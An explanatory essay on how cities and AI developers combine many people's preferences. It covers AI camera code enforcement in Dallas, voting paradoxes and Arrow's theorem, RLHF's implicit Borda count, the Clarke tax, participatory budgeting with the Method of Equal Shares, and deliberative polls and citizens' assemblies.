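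Dallas put 100 cameras on 50 of the trucks that collect branches and bulky rubbish, under a three-year contract worth about $2.6 million. The trucks photograph the city roughly every 30 days on their rounds. The software gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4, and staff decide what to do about it. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the score still influences which properties staff look at first, much as ranking does for cases at New York's child welfare agency.

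A camera removes two of the three conditions for a complaint, since nobody has to notice the problem or be willing to report it. But it detects only what is visible from the street. Dallas's cameras miss anything hidden behind a fence, and no camera on a truck can detect that a flat has no heating. If a city moves staff from answering complaints to checking photographs, tenants with problems indoors could end up worse off.

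Somebody also has to decide what counts as a problem. Cleveland's building and housing director, explaining what the software had to learn about debris, told Signal Cleveland, "It isn't two gum wrappers and one newspaper." TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* reports that one owner in Dallas received a score of 2 for the paint on a chimney. A photograph can show that the paint is peeling, but deciding whether that deserves an officer's time is a value judgement.

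Priorities matter more when problems are easy to detect. A city that finds far more problems than it can fix influences who gets help mostly by choosing which to handle first. A Cleveland councillor who photographs violations in her own ward said she already sends in more than the city can handle. In Dallas, officials worried from the start that they would never have enough officers to examine everything the cameras found.

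The City of Cleveland's *City Support Vehicle* asks people to keep filing 311 requests even for problems the car has spotted, because the requests help staff set priorities. This gives neighbours a say, but it also brings back the differences in reporting. If the car photographs two sagging porches and somebody has called about only one, the inspector may visit that one first.

### Who receives the notices

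Finding more tree hazards brings residents a service, but finding more code violations can bring them a bill. In about four months, the Dallas system flagged more than 21,000 addresses. By September 2026 the city had sent about 3,700 courtesy notices, opened around 300 further cases and issued 57 citations at 34 properties, according to *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026). Most of the early citations were in Southern Dallas. *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (Corning, 2026) cites an investigation by the television station NBC 5 that found citations fell disproportionately on homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs.

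The courtesy notices may affect more people than the citations. The city says the notices require nothing of owners, but one included the instruction to "correct the violations promptly to avoid further enforcement action". Dallas's chief data officer estimates that about 80% of owners comply after a letter. If that rate holds for these notices, roughly 3,000 homeowners will fix something, and some will struggle to pay for it.

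This can happen even if the software is just as accurate in poor areas as elsewhere. Owners with less money put off more repairs, so a camera that applied the same standard to every house would still flag more of theirs. Traffic cameras have had similar effects. ProPublica reports that Rochester, New York, ended its red-light camera programme in 2016 partly because drivers from low-income neighbourhoods received the most tickets.

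Enforcement that relies on complaints can be unfair too, since an owner's chance of a citation depends on how readily the neighbours call the city. But a complaint is some evidence that a house's condition bothers somebody, whereas a camera can flag peeling paint on a street where nobody minds it. Illegal dumping is a stronger case for cameras, because it usually harms people nearby. Chad West, a Dallas councillor who proposed ending the contract's funding, accepts using cameras for that purpose. He set his proposal aside after the city manager agreed to a December hearing on the cameras. West wants the hearing to cover their effect on families and who can see the images.

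## Combining many people's preferences into one decision

Even if a city knew exactly what each resident wanted, it would still have to decide what to do when they want different things. *Social choice theory* studies the rules for doing this. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a small grant:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bus shelter | Crossing | Trees |
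| Ben | Crossing | Trees | Bus shelter |
| Chloe | Trees | Bus shelter | Crossing |

Two of the three residents prefer the shelter to the crossing, two prefer the crossing to the trees, and two prefer the trees to the shelter. Whichever the city chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the city holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

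### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking, and asked which ones meet a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists them in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any rankings people might have.
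- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers the crossing to the trees, the group ranking puts the crossing higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of the crossing and the trees depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put the shelter.

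With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

The political scientist William Riker took this to mean that there is no coherent "will of the people". Most theorists now draw a milder conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, and study which conditions are worth giving up. The usual candidate is independence. Dropping it allows many rules, but they can disagree, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show with 23 voters:

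| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The same ballots can elect any of the three options, depending on the counting method. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* discards the narrowest victory in the majority cycle, and B wins.

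### Two ways round the theorem

One way to avoid cycles is to restrict the question. Suppose residents are deciding how many buses an hour a route should have. Each has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, and the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycles. If the number of residents is odd, the median resident's favourite beats every other number.

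This requires everyone's preferences to fit the same line. A shelter, a crossing and some trees have no natural order, and Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes all three rankings in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. Even preferences about bus frequency, which does have a natural order, can have more than one peak. A resident might give up her car for a bus every five minutes but otherwise prefer the city to save its money, so her preferences peak at both the highest and the lowest frequency.

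The other way is to consider how much people care. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it was meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Amartya Sen replied that good social decisions need more information than rankings contain. But a city can add up the strength of people's preferences only if it has a common scale. The logit formula doesn't supply one, and measuring in money gives more weight to people who have more of it. Sen preferred to compare what people are able to do and be, and planting trees where heat is most dangerous follows the same idea.

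### Reasons to misreport

Arrow took people's rankings as given. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that people can have reason to lie about them. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts all possible rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

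Single-peaked preferences also make it possible to combine ratings in a way that doesn't reward lying. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, each wanting the final score to be close to their own. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the final score is the average, honest ratings give a 5, and the third person can pull that down to 4 by reporting 0. If it is the median, the score is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by lying.

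Another solution is to pick one person at random and follow their ranking. People then have no reason to lie, because their ranking matters only if they are picked. But this ignores everyone else's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates that this method loses 26% of the achievable welfare on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers.

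### Counting uses is also an aggregation rule

A city still faces these problems if it uses behavioural data instead of a vote, because adding up boardings is itself an aggregation rule, and one that gives people unequal weight.

Suppose the city can add a bus to one of two routes. The first carries 200 commuters who each make 40 trips a month, and the second carries 1,000 people who each make four. The first route ranks higher if the city counts trips (8,000 to 4,000), but the second ranks higher if it counts people (1,000 to 200). Counting trips gives each commuter ten times the weight of an occasional rider and gives no weight to people whom no bus reaches.

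A voting rule is *anonymous* if swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, majority voting with unequal weights is not anonymous. Unequal weights may be justified for buses, because someone who travels every day probably has more at stake. But that is a value judgement, and frequency is a rough guide to what is at stake, since one trip a month to a hospital may matter more than forty to a gym.

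Software can apply these weights without anyone choosing them. If each trip is one row in the training data, a model that minimises its average error will fit frequent travellers best. An analyst who notices this can instead give each person the same total weight.

### What a model learns from pooled choices

AI developers face the same problem when they combine many people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of chatbot answers and say which is better. Developers fit a model that scores each answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. To fit the scoring model, they normally use the logit formula with two options, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, and assume that the same scores underlie everyone's choices.

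People disagree, so the fitting process has to reconcile their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ends up ranking the options by Borda count.

Suppose 55 residents rank a library first, a park second and a pool third, while 45 rank the park first, the pool second and the library third. The library beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But the Borda scores are 145 for the park, 110 for the library and 45 for the pool. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gives:

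| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Library or park | 55% | 37% |
| Library or pool | 55% | 73% |
| Park or pool | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks the park first and predicts that 63% of residents prefer it to the library, when only 45% do. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. If all 100 residents compare every pair, the park wins 145 comparisons, the library 110 and the pool 45, which are their Borda scores. An option with a higher fitted score also has more predicted wins, so the model ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

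The park is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank the library last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, though critics say this rewards blandness. The problem is that developers can adopt the Borda count without realising they have chosen a voting rule.

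The result also depends on whether the list includes the pool, even though every resident likes the pool less than the park. Without the pool, the library beats the park by 55 to 45. Adding a second, almost identical pool increases the park's lead over the library from 35 points to 80. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result. Near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives them less weight, but somebody still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

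Residents can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of the library's supporters falsely rank the park last, the park's score falls to 109 and the library wins.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a score for each option that can take any value. Records of public services are unlikely to meet these conditions, because people mostly choose between whatever is available nearby. For such data, the Borda count only roughly describes how a fitted model will behave.

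Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when the fitted ranking matches the average benefit to people. Roughly, it does if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option. It can fail if a minority cares much more about one option. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly high-income students. Those students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. That saves most users a small inconvenience but may leave poorer students not knowing how to pay for college.

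### How much welfare a rule can lose

Suppose a city can either resurface a car park or run a night bus. Sixty residents value the car park at 0.2 and the bus at 0.1. Forty value the bus at 0.9 and the car park at 0. The car park wins the vote, but its total value is 12 and the bus's is 42, so the best option is 3.5 times as good as the winner. A voting rule's *distortion* is the highest such ratio that any population could produce.

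If people always pick the option they prefer, their choices contain no information about how strongly they prefer it, and distortion can be very high. In the library example, the 55 might care a lot about the library while the 45 hardly care about any of the options. The Borda count would then choose a park that almost nobody values.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people sometimes pick the option they like less, and do so more often when they are nearly indifferent. Each person values each option between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably people pick their favourite. If β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, this falls to 62%. The frequency of these errors therefore gives some information about how strongly people prefer one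 option to the other.

It isn't enough information to find the best option every time. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below:

`(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))`

This is about 2.5 when β is 5. The proof uses a population in which a small minority cares a lot about one option. Suppose a fifth of residents value a night bus at 1 and 19 other projects at 0, while everyone else values the bus at 0 and each of the other projects at 0.1. With β at 5, the pooled choices split almost exactly 50:50 for every pair, so the city can only guess. The bus is worth 0.20 on average and each of the other projects 0.08, so a wrong guess loses about 60% of the achievable value.

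*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It gives each option a probability of being chosen, so that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. It would always choose the library in the earlier example, and would give each of Ana, Ben and Chloe's three projects a one-in-three chance. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning. In practice, developers also keep a model close to its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

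These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But their method gives different groups different results, as a chatbot can. It can't be used when a city has money for either a library or a park, because all residents must get the same one.

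Asking each person more questions can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. To use this method, a city would need to keep each person's answers together instead of pooling them with everyone else's.

### Should voting theory guide AI developers?

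Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. It may also make them more accurate, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

One proposal is to have a jury rank each set of answers and combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the model. Another is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. Either would make the rule for combining preferences visible, so people could argue about it.

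Social choice theory doesn't settle every question about how to combine preferences. Elections normally give voters equal weight, but AI developers may have reason to give more weight to experienced evaluators. Developers may also want to correct for people's mistakes, but this could become an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback.

Halpern and colleagues are sympathetic to the project but point out that classical voting theory leaves out much of what makes alignment difficult. It usually starts with a fixed list of options and a ranking from every voter, whereas an AI system has to generalise from a few people's views on a few answers to everything it might be asked. A voting rule's good properties can be lost in that generalisation. For example, a model that has to calculate scores from an answer's features can rank one answer below another even when every evaluator prefers the first.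 A public body would therefore need to test the trained system as well as choose a good rule.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to adding up people's preferences. The usual argument for doing so relies on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that if people and an AI system all make choices under uncertainty that satisfy the standard axioms of rationality, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the system must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. The paper rejects the idea that a rational or ethical system has to work this way, and argues that bargaining and social contracts are more politically workable when people disagree about values.

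It seems fair to criticise any developer who treats a weighted sum as neutral, especially since Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. But residents who bargain over a bus network must also choose a rule for what happens if they can't agree.

The choice of rule matters less when people mostly agree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* compares four datasets and finds high disagreement about chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. In the other two datasets, about allocating kidneys and donated food, people largely agreed on which factors should count in someone's favour and differed mainly on how much each should count.

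### The Clarke tax

Economists have also designed rules that measure intensity in money while giving people a reason to be honest. The best known is the *Clarke tax*, after the economist Edward Clarke. Suppose a street lamp costs 60 and three residents would share the cost equally:

| Resident | Value of the lamp | Share of the cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 5 | 20 | −15 |
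| Chloe | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The net gains add up to 5, so the city installs the lamp. Without Ana, the total would be −25 and the city would not install it. Because her report changes the outcome, she pays a further 25, which is the combined net loss to Ben and Chloe. Neither Ben's report nor Chloe's changes the outcome, so they pay only their shares.

Ana pays 45 for a lamp worth 50 to her. If she reported 500, she would still pay 45, because the extra charge depends only on what the others report. If she tried to free ride by reporting 40, the total would fall to −5 and she would lose the lamp. She therefore does best by telling the truth. As *Introduction to mechanism design* explains, this doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the rule assumes preferences in which money has a steady value to each person. The rule also doesn't require the budget to balance.

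Governments rarely use the Clarke tax, and the example shows several reasons why. Ben and Chloe lose 15 and 10, but if the city compensated them from Ana's tax of 25, they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The money therefore has to go elsewhere. On this street, the surplus is more than two fifths of the cost of the lamp, although Tideman describes the surplus from the tax as very small.

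The rule is also open to collusion, as Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Clarke Tax* notes. Suppose Ben and Chloe agree to claim that the lamp would harm each of them by 20 units. The net gains then add up to −50, so there is no lamp. Neither pays a charge, because the other's false report would have been enough to block the lamp.

Some of the bills would be hard to defend politically. Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* points out that someone whose report blocks a project owes a charge for what the others lose, so people may have to pay even if the city builds nothing. He proposes a version that avoids this. Sinn (1986) adds that the charge ignores what a person can afford, so it could bankrupt them. Because the rule uses money to measure how strongly people feel, a rich resident who would quite like a lamp can outweigh two poor neighbours who would much rather keep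 their 20.

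## Votes on public budgets

Participatory budgeting avoids the Clarke tax's bias towards the rich by letting residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and more than 7,000 cities now use it, according to *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque* (Frederick, 2026). Each city still decides how much money residents can allocate. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halved the amount to $500,000 this year, according to *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off* (Metcalf, 2026).

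### From idea to funded project

Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people, held its first such vote in 2023, with 50,000 francs to spend. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), in *Stadtidee*, the city's final report, describe each stage:

1. *Proposals.* For five weeks, anyone could submit an idea online. The city received 161.
2. *Screening.* City staff checked whether the ideas were feasible, and proposers met to improve or merge them. After rejections, withdrawals and mergers, 33 ideas were left for the ballot.
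3. *Voting.* Over two weeks in June, each voter distributed 10 points among at least three projects.
4. *Counting.* The city used a rule to turn the points into a list of 17 winners. They ranged from a 500-franc remembrance trail to 10,000 francs' worth of summer film nights at the swimming pool.
5. *Delivery.* The proposers had to carry out their own ideas. By the end of 2024 they had completed nine, five had extensions, and three had fallen through, including a community field for which there was no suitable land.

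Asking people what they want costs more than counting bus passengers. By January 2025 Aarau had spent about 29,000 francs on the winning projects and 59,000 on outside support, publicity and events. These figures exclude staff time, which at the busiest stage was more than half of a full-time post. Future rounds should be cheaper, since some of the work went into explaining an unfamiliar process and supporting a research project.

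### Two ways to count

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. This can leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose a city has a budget of 100 and ten voters, six in the north and four in the south:

| Project | Cost | Approved by | Usual rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First northern project | 50 | All 6 northern voters | Funded | Funded |
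| Second northern project | 50 | All 6 northern voters | Funded | Not funded |
| Southern project | 40 | All 4 southern voters | Not funded | Funded |

Under the usual rule, 60% of the voters decide how to spend 100% of the money. The *Method of Equal Shares* instead gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps, which work like this in the example:

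1. Divide the budget equally, so that each voter has 10. The money is virtual, and voters don't pay anything themselves.
2. Rule out any project whose supporters can't cover its cost between them. At this point all three projects are affordable.
3. Fund the affordable project with the most votes and split its cost equally among its supporters. The northern projects tie, so the city picks one at random. Its six supporters pay 8.33 each and have 1.67 left.
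4. Repeat with the remaining money. The northern voters now have only 10 between them, so they can't afford their second project. The four southern voters pay 10 each for theirs.
5. Stop when no remaining project is affordable. The city has spent 90 and has 10 left over.

If a supporter can't afford an equal share of a project's cost, she pays whatever she has left and the other supporters make up the difference. Her vote then counts as a fraction, so if she can pay half as much as each of the others, it counts as half a vote.

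Equal Shares can produce a smaller total benefit than the usual rule. In the example, the usual rule gives each northern voter two projects they approved, or 12 across all voters, while Equal Shares gives every voter one, or 10 in total. Preferring the Equal Shares result means caring about how the benefits are spread as well as how large they are.

The method can also pass over popular projects that are expensive. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds, using data from past elections, that the method tends to drop some of the four projects with the most support. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, suggests splitting large projects into stages that residents can fund over several years. That could work for a network of cycle lanes, but not for a footbridge, which can't be used until it is finished.

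### What to do with the leftovers

The example leaves 10% of the budget unspent, and real elections can leave much more. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that the basic method spent only 60–70% of the budget in simulations with ballots from Warsaw. This happens mainly because many people vote for only one or two projects, and their shares go unspent if those projects lose. Unspent money annoys residents whose projects it could have paid for, and many governments cut the next budget of a department that underspends, as *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) points out.

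The standard solution is to pretend that the budget is larger. The city raises every voter's share one unit at a time and reruns the method after each increase. It stops when no other project fits within the real budget, or just before the winning projects would exceed it.

Suppose two of the northern voters had also approved a bench costing 10. After paying for the first northern project, they have only 3.33 left between them, so they can't afford the bench. If the city raises everyone's share from 10 to 14, they can afford it, and the city spends exactly 100. But those two voters have then directed 13.33 each, compared with 10 for each southern voter and 8.33 for each of the other northern voters. Voters no longer direct equal parts of the budget, and the more a city has to raise the shares, the more unequal those parts can become.

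A city can reduce the amount of money left over by requiring people to vote for several projects, as Aarau did. It can also save leftover money for the following year, or give it to the most popular projects that missed out, though this makes the result less proportional. Chicago has used a flexible part of such a budget to repair potholes.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. Its 6,586 voters had 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects and funded 30 of the 64 on the ballot. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, applied the usual rule to the same ballots for comparison:

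| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with no winning project | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of winning projects per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Furthest any resident lives from a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Here Equal Shares did better than the usual rule on both the average and the spread, because it replaced four expensive projects with 11 cheaper ones that had more votes in total. The usual rule would have funded nothing in the south of the municipality.

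A project with many supporters could still lose. An educational path would have cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 złoty left when it was considered, largely because 43% of them had also voted for a more popular plan to replant green areas.

Flis and colleagues, who include some of the method's inventors, overstate its effect when they write that it gave each voter equal influence. The town had to raise each voter's share from about 151 złoty to 313, so it handed out roughly twice as much virtual money as it had in its budget. Some voters could direct up to 313 złoty, and the 18% with no winning project directed none. About half of the voters had chosen only one project.

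In Aarau, Equal Shares funded 17 projects instead of the seven that the usual rule would have funded. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the winners came from every district, whereas the usual rule would have picked only projects in the central district or for the city as a whole. But the city had told proposers beforehand that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. Pournaras found that the average proposal's share of the budget was 48% smaller than is typical under the usual rule. Residents would probably have proposed different projects under the usual rule, so the gap between 17 and seven is hard to interpret.

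Evidence is mixed on whether people thought the process was fair. Pournaras, whose university worked with Aarau on the vote, reports that 26% more people preferred the new voting methods after using them, and 44% more found them fairer. However, 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 the one after it, and those who stayed were probably more enthusiastic than average. In a separate city survey of people who had proposed ideas, 94% were positive about the ideas stage but only 62% about the vote, the lowest figure for any stage.

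### A committee in Winterthur

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a more demanding version in Winterthur, another Swiss city. The money came from a cultural foundation rather than the public budget. The organisers drew 250 residents by lot, of whom 42 agreed to take part and 38 stayed. Each received 500 francs for several days of work.

The committee agreed on eight aims for cultural funding, such as arousing curiosity and bringing people together, and voted on how much weight each should have. Half of the virtual budget went to the members in equal shares, and half went to the aims according to their weights. Small groups then awarded points to the projects that best served each aim. A project won if the money from its individual supporters and from the aims it served covered its cost. Each winner came with a "voting receipt" showing how much money came from each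 supporter and each aim. For example, a puppet theatre that wanted to tour neighbourhoods by bicycle needed both sources of money to reach its 14,893 francs.

The committee funded 43 of 121 projects. The usual rule would have funded 35 using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. The votes showed no sign that members considered a project's cost, so the counting method produced the larger number of small projects.

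Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part in choosing projects. This doesn't necessarily mean they approved of the algorithm, which several didn't understand. One hadn't followed the method but thought it was good that "somehow everything was taken into account". Another said that some members hadn't realised small projects needed fewer points. The members were volunteers who had spent days on a task the researchers had helped to design, so an ordinary electorate might be less trusting.

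### Who votes

Equal Shares divides the budget equally, but only among people who vote. If two of the four southern voters in the earlier example don't vote, the other two can't afford their project. Once the city raises each voter's share to use up the budget, both northern projects win, as they would under the usual rule.

Turnout is usually low. Garg cites participatory budgets in which at most 5% of eligible people voted. He estimates turnout in New York at under 2%, since fewer than 100,000 of almost 8 million residents over the age of 10 vote. Only some council districts take part, so turnout within those districts must be higher.

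Aarau did better but fell well short of its target of 5,000 voters. Pournaras counts 1,703 voters and 14,310 eligible people, a turnout of 12%. But the city's report says only 1,330 of the voters were from Aarau. If the 14,310 are all residents, turnout among them was about 9%, even though the city had sent leaflets to every household twice.

A small electorate could still be a fair sample of the population, but it often isn't. Studies that Garg reviews found unequal participation by race, education, immigration status and home ownership. Others found that participatory budgeting draws in disadvantaged groups who take little part in politics otherwise, perhaps because it is often open to children and people without citizenship. Cities can advertise to groups who vote less, or give their votes more weight when the result is only advisory. (Researchers have also tested AI predictions of how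 non-voters would have voted.)

### Does spending become fairer?

Garg describes the evidence on public budget votes as mixed too. According to Yang and Scheurer, early studies in Brazil found that participatory budgeting moved money towards poorer districts and basic services. As the idea spread to Europe, North America and elsewhere, budgets were often smaller and residents less involved. A vote on a small fund may do little to change who benefits from public spending.

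Whether Equal Shares is fairer also depends on what "fairer" means. In Wieliczka and Aarau, it spread projects across more places and left fewer voters with none of the projects they voted for, but the results don't show that more money went to the people with the greatest need. If every district gets a flower bed, the spending is evenly spread, but the district with the worst housing gains no more than the richest one.

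### What a ballot can and can't express

Residents can vote for things that don't exist yet and so have no usage data. They can also vote for services they will never use, as when a man without children votes for a playground. Manski's resident who thinks poorer districts should get buses first can't express that view by catching her own bus, but she could vote for it.

It is hard to tell whether a vote expresses the voter's own tastes or a judgement on behalf of the city. When Winterthur's committee used a simpler process in 2024, several members were unsure which their votes should express. This was one reason for separating individual votes from the groups' points the following year. An ordinary ballot mixes tastes and judgements, so a system that learned from it couldn't distinguish a parent who wants to use the playground from a neighbour who thinks local children ought to have one.

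Voters can also choose only from the options on the ballot. The New York City Council's process accepts only physical improvements, such as resurfacing a road, renovating a school or building a bus shelter. It excludes after-school programmes and extra bus services. New York has a second, citywide vote that covers some running costs, according to WNYC's *The vote is in for The People's Money*. The whole budget for Aarau's vote came to a little over two francs per resident. Voters there could choose between a herb garden and a football project, but they couldn't move money from roads to nurseries.

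A longer ballot would leave out less but require more effort from voters. Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025) warn in *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* that too many options can overwhelm people, and Aarau's ballot already had 33.

Even a long ballot has no room for reasons or amendments. In Wieliczka, 292 people voted for a 74,000-złoty eco-playground, which lost because the money its supporters had left was about 700 złoty short. Their votes don't show whether they would have been just as happy with a slightly smaller playground.

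## Deliberation and its use by AI systems

*Deliberation* means learning about an issue and hearing other people's reasons before deciding what to do. Unlike a ballot, it can change the options. If Wieliczka's residents had met to discuss the eco-playground, somebody could have proposed a slightly smaller one. Deliberation can also change what people want. A shopkeeper who opposes a bus lane may drop his objection when he learns that it won't remove any parking, or when a neighbour explains that she needs the bus to get to dialysis.

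Deliberation is an awkward preference signal because people's answers can change during it. A city that asks a shopkeeper what he wants before and after a weekend of deliberation may get two different answers and have to decide which to use. The usual argument for the later answer is that he knows more by then. But what he knows depends on who wrote the briefing and who sat at his table, so the organisers have some of the same power as whoever draws up a ballot.

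### How far opinions move

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll* to measure how people's opinions change when they deliberate. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without attending, so researchers can separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

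In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend, in an experiment called America in One Room, and surveyed a control group of 844. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats who attended, support for giving every child a government-funded bond at birth fell from 62% to 21%. These were among the largest shifts. Opinions in the control group moved much less.

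Fishkin's team surveyed both groups again about a year later. Attendees still voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to a lasting rise in political engagement. This is better evidence that the weekend had some lasting effect than that any particular opinion lasted. *California Considers* (2023) used the same format, also with a control group, for 56 policies in one state.

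Discussion may also make preferences easier to combine. The political theorist Christian List and colleagues found that people's rankings were closer to single-peaked after deliberative polls, which makes Condorcet's cycles less likely. For example, people can agree that the question is how many buses to run while still disagreeing about the number.

### Choosing a panel by lot

A *citizens' assembly* usually goes further than a poll because its members write recommendations together. In late 2024, organisers in Deschutes County, Oregon, sent letters to 12,500 residents and chose 30 of them to discuss youth homelessness over two weekends. The residents wrote 23 recommendations, each with more than 77% approval. The case comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, published in June 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

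The people who accept such an invitation differ from those who don't, so organisers set quotas for things like age and education. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees, but only half of adults do. A panel of ten needs five people from each group, so a graduate has a one in 16 chance of selection and a non-graduate has a one in four chance.

When a panel must meet many quotas at once, a poorly designed selection method can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. An algorithm called LEXIMIN avoids this by holding a lottery between whole panels that each meet every quota. It sets the odds to make the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on.

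The algorithm can balance only the attributes it receives. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in Britain which of two hypothetical panel members would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing a political party mattered far more than sharing an age group, gender or region. For a climate assembly, party also mattered most when the profiles showed it, and concern about climate mattered most when they did not.

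The researchers then treated their respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew panels from it. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's climate views no better than simple random samples, and adding a quota for party hardly helped. Only a quota for climate concern made a large difference. A city choosing a panel on bus lanes should therefore probably ask volunteers how they travel and what they think of bus lanes, as well as their age.

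### Polis and the Taiwanese taxi dispute

Polis is an open-source platform that collects opinions from far more people than an assembly can seat. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents a lot of quarrelling but also leaves out much of the reasoning that makes deliberation useful.

The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that have support in every group. To do this, it multiplies together the shares of each group who agree, with a small adjustment for statements that few people have voted on. Suppose 80 participants mostly favour Uber and 20 mostly favour taxis:

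| Statement | Uber group | Taxi group | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Uber operate freely | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Require every driver to have the same insurance | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.46 |
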